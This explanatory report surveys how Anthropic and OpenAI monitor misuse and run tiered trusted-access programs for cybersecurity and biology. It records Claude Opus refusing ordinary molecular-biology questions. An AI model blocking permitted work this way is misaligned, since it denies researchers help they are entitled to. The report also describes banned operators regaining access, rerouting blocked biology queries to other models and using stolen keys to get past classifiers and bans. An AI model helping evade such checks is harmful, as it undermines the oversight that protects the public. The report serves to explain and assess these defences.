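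Despite the bans, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using new consumer subscriptions to develop the platform, and had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents describing it. Anthropic's classifier had blocked the original requests. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm.

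Bans had a similarly short effect on a much larger operation. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Stolen keys can also give attackers weeks of access. A French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes several days can only limit further damage from a break-in that fast.

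### Monitoring needs records

Many business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each exchange as soon as it has answered the request. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it passes through, but nobody can look back over a month of activity and connect one request to another.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its strongest models. The rule didn't affect ordinary chat users because the company already stored their conversations. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had explained why it needed to keep data for a meaningful period, but not why that period should be 30 days.

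Cloud resale complicates this further, because many customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying directly from Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the retained data stays with Amazon, even though Anthropic knows most about how people misuse Claude.

Bedrock also lacked a way for people to review automated safety flags. Anthropic normally requires this review in its program that loosens cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* therefore limits access through Bedrock to organizations that the company has exempted from data retention. Oddly, a customer with no stored records may be able to join, while one whose records Amazon keeps cannot. Anthropic chooses which organizations to exempt, so it may have good reason to trust them, but it is relying on that trust instead of monitoring.

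### The privacy objection

Businesses strongly resisted the retention rule. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms hold information they may not be free to share. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, many could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy requirements, including the European Union's data protection law. Customers also told Anthropic that letting another company store their data meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Some said that only their own staff, already trained and cleared, could review the material.

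Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. It replied that it could not detect attacks spread over many sessions without keeping data, that it deletes most of the data after 30 days, and that it never trains models on business customers' data without explicit permission. This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that Anthropic must keep them itself.

Anthropic conceded this in September 2026 when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design that lets a business store the records in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. They alert the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.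 Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

A public beta opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain no prompts or answers and can feed into a company's existing security software. The beta includes Bedrock, where Amazon runs the safeguards itself, although Anthropic's help page for the cyber program still describes Bedrock access as waiting for the new system.

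This arrangement suits a bank that loses an API key or finds its AI agent exceeding its instructions, because the bank wants to know about the problem. It offers much less protection if the customer is misusing the model, since the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic therefore has to choose eligible customers carefully. Vetting the direct customer may not be enough, because the chikungunya platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention even after the bans.

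OpenAI instead kept zero retention and introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the data can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but doesn't see the prompts or answers. This gives the company a chance to act against a dishonest customer, but with less evidence to tell misuse from a false alarm.

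OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models after written notice. It then stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

Individual subscribers did not get the same concession. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June policy would still apply to non-enterprise users of the strongest models.

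Anthropic's biology investigations show how much a developer can learn from stored conversations. In one, a researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research program and told it to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. The classifier allowed most of the work, as Anthropic had intended, because it targets known weapons and the research had plausible medical uses. When Anthropic investigated the researcher's accounts, it found the wider context worrying. It banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region and did not accuse the researcher of intending harm.

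Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues that such information can help governments understand and prepare for threats. That may be true, but the search also involves a private company examining the unpublished work of scientists, most of whom have done nothing dangerous. Automatic deletion and access logs limit this intrusion but do not eliminate it.

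### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

Bans would be harder to evade if developers knew who was behind each account. Anthropic asks individuals applying to its cyber program for government photo ID, and may also ask for a live selfie. In some of the cases it investigated, opening an ordinary account evidently required much less proof of identity. One account, created with a randomly generated email address, served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. People running influence operations used foreign phone numbers and switched between accounts.

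Checking every user's identity would make it harder for banned users to return. It would also require millions of honest people, including those with private questions about their health or legal problems, to hand over personal documents and give up anonymity. Someone using a stolen API key would avoid the check, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Some criminals can also pass identity checks. One group that Anthropic investigated had built up a stock of verified accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces.

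## How do trusted-access programs for cybersecurity work, and who gets in?

Identity checks are easier to justify, for both the developer and the user, when the user wants more than an ordinary account offers. For example, a security tester might show a passport to use a model that will write working attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programs for such users, and both rebuilt them during 2026 as their models became better at hacking.

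### Why developers vet cybersecurity users

Attackers and defenders often send the same request, as with the web-server flaw described earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may be someone else's. Telling attackers from defenders requires information about the user, including who employs them and which systems they have permission to test, and a more accurate classifier would not provide it.

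Refusing everyone who asks also denies help to defenders. OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to get its best tools first. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

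A developer can loosen safeguards for vetted users by relaxing the classifiers around an ordinary model or by training a separate version of the model to refuse less, and OpenAI does both.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only program. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

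In April OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced additional tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse less security work. It could also help members reverse-engineer compiled software, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts need this because they usually don't have the malware's source code.

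OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of security companies, other organizations and researchers. It warned that customers who had zero data retention or used the model through another company's platform might get less access, because OpenAI could see less of what they were doing. Banks such as Citi and security companies such as CrowdStrike had joined the wider program by mid-April, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

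By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, members of Trusted Access had the same model with looser classifiers, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test.

### The same flaw at three levels of access

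OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differ. A user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user gets either a warning about possible cybersecurity risk or a partial answer, in which GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit but offers alternatives, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions of the software. A member of Trusted Access gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

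The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the Trusted Access member, and offers to help check systems the member owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack on the live site and tests it on the practice server, where it breaks in and reads basic system information.

Neither request contains evidence that the user has permission to attack the site. The safety of the last answer therefore depends on how well OpenAI vetted the customer and whether the customer keeps a promise to test only authorized systems.

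### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI split it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removed the outer classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work such as analyzing malware or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model for authorized attack testing and advanced research.

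OpenAI tested how often each option would respond to requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model's own refusal training still applied. OpenAI had to train a different model to overcome those refusals. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defense. It also counts responses without measuring their quality. On another OpenAI test, of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter reports.

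OpenAI has also changed its limits on members. In May, it listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards still blocked for Trusted Access members. In one of its August examples, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused a request for a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a person logged in to websites, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a tool might be needed by a thief or by a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems.

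Blue has become less useful for OpenAI's strongest models. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general-purpose models. They get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organization also has Red approval. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so an organization that wants fewer refusals on those models has to use Red.

The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5 and rates Critical for cybersecurity. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. A Red organization needs separate approval for this model and must send any API requests from approved network addresses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model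 was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which matters because an agent could attack the wrong system even when its user is honest.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. It gave the model to about 50 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before similar models became public or reached criminals.

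Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which was free to join and had one level of access. Ordinary security firms could apply, and vetted professionals got looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. The program did not include Mythos, a more powerful model.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, for a total of around 200. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that the new members came from sectors with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Many of them supply software that critical infrastructure depends on. IT-Online reported that the new members were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic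 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that blocked much cybersecurity work, and offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. In August Anthropic began giving other customers indirect access to Mythos 5. Businesses could have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch cannot steer the model toward an attack.

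### Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include Mythos models, and each tier permits more dangerous work than the one before it.

Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, responding to break-ins and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt bugs for rewards. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

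Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits and other attack tools. Only organizations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users. An in-house team must show that its employer has an established security program, that someone in authority approves each test in advance, and that the testers have relevant credentials or published work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

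Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that transfer money between banks. Each organization can have up to 25 users and must explain what it needs to do that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth with the US government and sets no deadline for a decision. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models.

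The security requirements also rise. Defense members need multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. From December 15, 2026, they must use a type that resists phishing and stop using API keys. Organizations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized members also need single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

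Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so approved users still face the usual restrictions on biology.

The two companies' programs compare as follows:

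| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Identity check for individuals; separate review for organizations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie for individuals; organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number |
| Who may apply | Adults and organizations for Blue; organizations only for Red | Individuals and organizations for Defense; organizations only for the higher tiers |
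| What approval unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Looser cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with more types of work in higher tiers |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors use; zero data retention needs separate approval | Anthropic retains data and has people review flags, with some exemptions |
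| Grounds for withdrawal | An individual no longer has the required security setup or paid plan, or OpenAI makes another eligibility or policy decision | A member breaks Anthropic's policies or serves customers without approval |

Google and Microsoft are early Glasswing partners and distributors in Anthropic's program. Both sell Claude through their cloud services, and customers can link their cloud accounts and apply for any of the three tiers.

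### Wide access or early restriction

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to disagree on principle about who should get access. OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria and automated checks to avoid making arbitrary choices about who could use its tools. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Many readers would have taken this as a criticism of Anthropic, which was then giving Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organizations.

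Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company restricted Mythos because a wider release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. As far as the company knew, no developer had built them. Keeping the group small gave defenders time to repair the most important software.

Small and large programs each have a weakness. A few dozen large organizations can't repair all the software that everyone else uses, and a hospital outside the program remains exposed once criminals get similar models. But a program with thousands of members gives attackers more accounts to steal or imitate.

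OpenAI's later decisions suggest that the two companies' access policies differed partly because of the models involved. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 only High for cybersecurity. When it released a specialized model that it rated Critical, it started with a small, selected group, like Anthropic. Anthropic, meanwhile, widened access as it improved its classifiers and access controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly switched positions on access for individuals. An independent researcher can now get looser safeguards on Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, but cannot apply for them on GPT-6.2 Astra. The researcher still can't use Defense Access to develop exploits, so Anthropic is offering individuals a stronger model for a limited range of work.

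### Who decides who counts as a defender?

Critics can object that two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Both AI companies profit from restricting access because it lets them sell abilities that would be too dangerous to offer to everyone.

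Access may give a firm a large advantage. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published his comment in its own announcement, so it probably chose a favorable example. But if other firms have similar results, a competitor without access would struggle to keep up.

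The companies can reply that somebody has to decide, and that published criteria are better than private favors. Anthropic lists fairly specific evidence for Red Team Access, much of it from bodies that Anthropic doesn't control. But meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion favors well-known organizations and is hard to reconcile with the objective tests OpenAI promised in April.

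Appeals are also weak. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company has admitted that it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical problem in its verification process, and it apologized and asked them to apply again. One user reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they lost access after more than a month and then failed the new check. Support staff told this user that they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. The thread doesn't show whether the second decision was wrong, and the user apparently couldn't tell either.

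Both companies let users without approval review their own code, repair known flaws and plan their defenses. Businesses can also buy products built on the stronger models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner program that lets approved companies build its cyber models into their products and services. These products let more businesses benefit from the models, but they also strengthen the chosen partners, because a business without direct access has to buy from one of them.

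Price is another barrier. OpenAI offers subsidized access to critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

### Individuals and foreign applicants

Both companies give individuals less access than they give organizations. An independent researcher can check a suspected flaw with Anthropic's Defense Access, but has to join a qualifying organization to use Claude for full exploit development. At OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to apply for Blue.

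These limits exclude some highly skilled people, since independent researchers find many serious flaws. But there are practical reasons for them. An employer can run background checks, manage computers and confirm that a client has authorized a test. An individual may be just as careful, but the developer has fewer ways to check.

Applicants abroad face further hurdles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In an October version of its program rules, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to provide access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

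Compelled access is a reasonable concern because even an honest company may have no legal way to refuse its government's demand for access. But denying that company access leaves its systems less protected, and the people this could harm, such as patients in its country's hospitals, had no say in the law. A foreign organization seeking Specialized Access also depends on a review involving the US government, which may have its own reasons for wanting some countries' infrastructure better protected than others'.

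Lacking access to the top tier may matter less in practice than it sounds. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure and that running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. A foreign grid operator that passed the ordinary checks could therefore use Mythos to investigate an intrusion, even if it couldn't use it to rehearse an attack on the grid.

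### Stolen and shared access

A vetted account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one because the developer has already loosened the safeguards on it. If the account is stolen, the real owner's good reputation may also make the thief's suspicious requests look like normal work.

OpenAI's physical security keys protect against password theft because the secret that proves the user's identity can't be copied off the key. A criminal who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI has required individual members to have a key since October 1. Members of an approved organization also have to switch on Daybreak in the coding tool Codex, where it is off by default. This limits accidental use of the looser safeguards, but an intruder who controls the account could presumably switch it on too.

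Stolen API keys are a different problem because software can use them without anyone logging in. Until December 15, Anthropic allows Defense members to use keys that expire within seven days. The seven-day limit would have cut short the suspected ShinyHunters operation, which used one stolen key for weeks, but one of its intrusions took only a few hours. Ending the use of API keys removes this weakness.

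None of these controls stops an approved user from misusing the model or handing its output to someone else. Anthropic requires background checks for the higher tiers and lets organizations add only people on the team named in the application. A limit of 25 or 75 users makes it easier to trace suspicious activity to a person. But closing an account doesn't recover a working exploit that a dishonest employee has already copied.

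Companies could also pass on access by reselling it. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access, build it into a product or route outsiders' requests through their accounts, unless they have joined its separate partner program. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member offers customers. In an approved managed service, the member's staff operate Claude, check the results and give the customer only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

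Resellers have already hidden who was using ordinary Claude accounts, which is the problem these rules address. But a member who deliberately breaks the rules won't volunteer the information, so the developer still has to monitor account use to detect resale.

### Flaws found and fixed

The best argument for trusted access is the number of flaws that defenders have found. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. By October, more than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, had received a critical or high severity rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. That estimate is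 less certain than the count, since the partners that responded may have found more flaws than the rest.

One partner, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Another partner, the internet company Cloudflare, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and reported fewer false alarms than it gets from human testers.

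False alarms matter because a maintainer has to investigate each report. In an early scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By June, independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed over 90% of them. This is good evidence that the model was finding real flaws, though more than two-thirds of the high or critical reports were still unchecked.

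OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let an intruder gain greater control. In August, OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. The same model built working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Firefox result suggests that defenders need a long head start, because Mozilla had already repaired 271 flaws with Anthropic's help earlier in the year.

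Some of the benefit came without restricted models. Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks while it still ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8. By April, OpenAI's Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. There is also no comparison group to show how many attacks the trusted-access programs prevented, or how many more flaws a wider release would have fixed.

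Finding flaws is now often faster than fixing them. Anthropic told CyberScoop that the bottleneck is the human capacity to assess flaws, report them and produce patches. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who may not have time to handle many reports at once. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security supports automated patching as well as scanning, but it pays in Claude credits, which a project can't use to hire someone to review the patches.

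## How do safeguards and trusted access work in biology?

Software maintainers can eventually fix flaws even if they fall behind on bug reports, and each patch protects everyone who installs it. If a model tells someone how to make a virus more dangerous, the developer can ban the user but can't take the answer back. The closest thing to a patch is a vaccine or a drug, which takes much longer to make than a software update. When the World Health Organization declared an Ebola emergency in May 2026, the strain responsible had no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

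The harm developers fear is also rarer in biology than in hacking, and potentially much larger. Criminals use AI for hacking often enough that developers can study real cases and adjust their safeguards. In biology, there are far fewer cases to study and a single failure could kill thousands of people, so developers tend to block more and accept more false positives.

Defenders also have some advantages in biology. A chatbot's answer does no harm until someone with a laboratory, materials and practical skill acts on it. That takes time and gives others, including the companies that make DNA to order, a chance to intervene. Vetting can also be easier than in cybersecurity. A good security researcher may work alone on a laptop, but biologists who handle dangerous organisms usually work for an institution that has a biosafety committee and controls who may enter its laboratories.

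Knowing who a user is matters because legitimate biology research can look alarming. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom (The Next Web, *Access versus catastrophe*, 2026).

### How much can a model help a beginner?

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet. Participants then worked in a real laboratory on tasks, such as growing cells, that together represented producing a virus from its genetic material.

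The models made no significant difference. Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn a typical beginner into a capable virologist. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because only about nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Small effects matter more here than in most fields, because a few extra successes could do great harm if the people who succeed want to cause an epidemic.

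Models have also improved since then. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks. That August, it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory evidence of binding to five targets.

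These results don't show that a beginner would now do better in the laboratory, since designing a protein on a computer and keeping cells alive are different skills. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out. Steph Guerra, who led a report on AI and biological weapons for the research organization RAND, told Owens in August that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

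Beginners are also only part of the threat. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, including the chikungunya project, in which the users were scientists. A trained virologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain how to grow cells, but might benefit from help with design or analysis, which the trial did not test.

### What blocking costs biologists

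Strict filters interfere with a lot of ordinary work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe Claude Opus refusing test questions about DNA structure and about k-mers, the short runs of DNA letters that software uses to compare genomes. In the same week, Opus freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A filter this inconsistent can frustrate honest users without reliably stopping people who intend harm.

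In September, Constantinides and Quick asked several models about a way to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that a laboratory can identify the microbes in them. The method uses saponin, a soap-like chemical from plants. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.

Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, gave Opus 5's answer 75%. The open models' answers scored between 60% and 85%. The two best came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at their highest effort settings, and DeepSeek's cost five cents. At the effort setting that Opus 5 used, none of the open models beat it. This was one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers, so we can't conclude much about which models are better at biology. But it shows how easily a researcher can get around a refusal by using another model.

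The refusal therefore caused these two researchers little disruption. A refusal halfway through a long task is worse, and The Next Web reported that some Fable 5 users had sessions stop that way. Neither account measures how much research biologists have lost.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor biologists who move to an open-weight model, and people with bad intentions who do the same. Blocking a request reduces the danger only if the blocked model can give help that isn't easily available elsewhere. Anthropic says this is true of Fable 5's most dangerous abilities, but help with the saponin question was plainly easy to find elsewhere.

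### OpenAI's programs for biologists

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted version of its services. To apply, an institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and request an application from its account representative. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and how it plans to use the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks.

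OpenAI has a separate application, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organizations that want to use its main models for biology. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits the organization's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The organization must have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. If a breach of the terms leads to a claim from a third party, the organization generally has to cover OpenAI's costs, which gives it a financial reason to supervise its scientists.

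GPT-Rosalind goes further because it is a separate model for life-science research. OpenAI announced it in April 2026, in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, for approved business customers in the United States. The first users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the person applying also goes through a government ID check. In June, OpenAI extended the program to eligible organizations worldwide, as described in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

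The June version relied unusually heavily on vetting. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treated trusted access as the "primary safeguard". The model would still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. But OpenAI did not use the automated monitors that can stop its main models' answers in real time. It used classifiers and account-level signals to look for misuse, and could then ask the customer questions, narrow their access or withdraw it.

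This choice is risky in biology because nobody can take back a leaked answer. OpenAI can reply, as it did for ChatGPT agent, that it would have time to act after spotting misuse. That argument is reasonable for a complicated project, but it depends on reviewers recognizing the misuse, and a dishonest scientist at a vaccine company would have a plausible explanation for almost any question.

OpenAI also limited GPT-Rosalind-5.5's abilities by not training it specifically on virology, and the model did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on a test of diagnosing failed virology experiments. It scored higher on practical laboratory questions in general, with 63.2% against 55.8%, but its lead was smaller in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%). Many approved laboratories therefore probably benefited more from having a model that would answer their questions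 than from its improved abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two current tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced biology and requires a further review. Both tiers accept only organizations, whereas some of the cybersecurity programs also admit individuals. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories. The laboratory's head or another designated leader applies, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

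OpenAI's options for biologists are:

| Program | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a verifiable research purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research |
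| Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; for a limited group, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored GPT-Rosalind access, without the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Research teams and companies working on defenses | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API |

### Rosalind Biodefense

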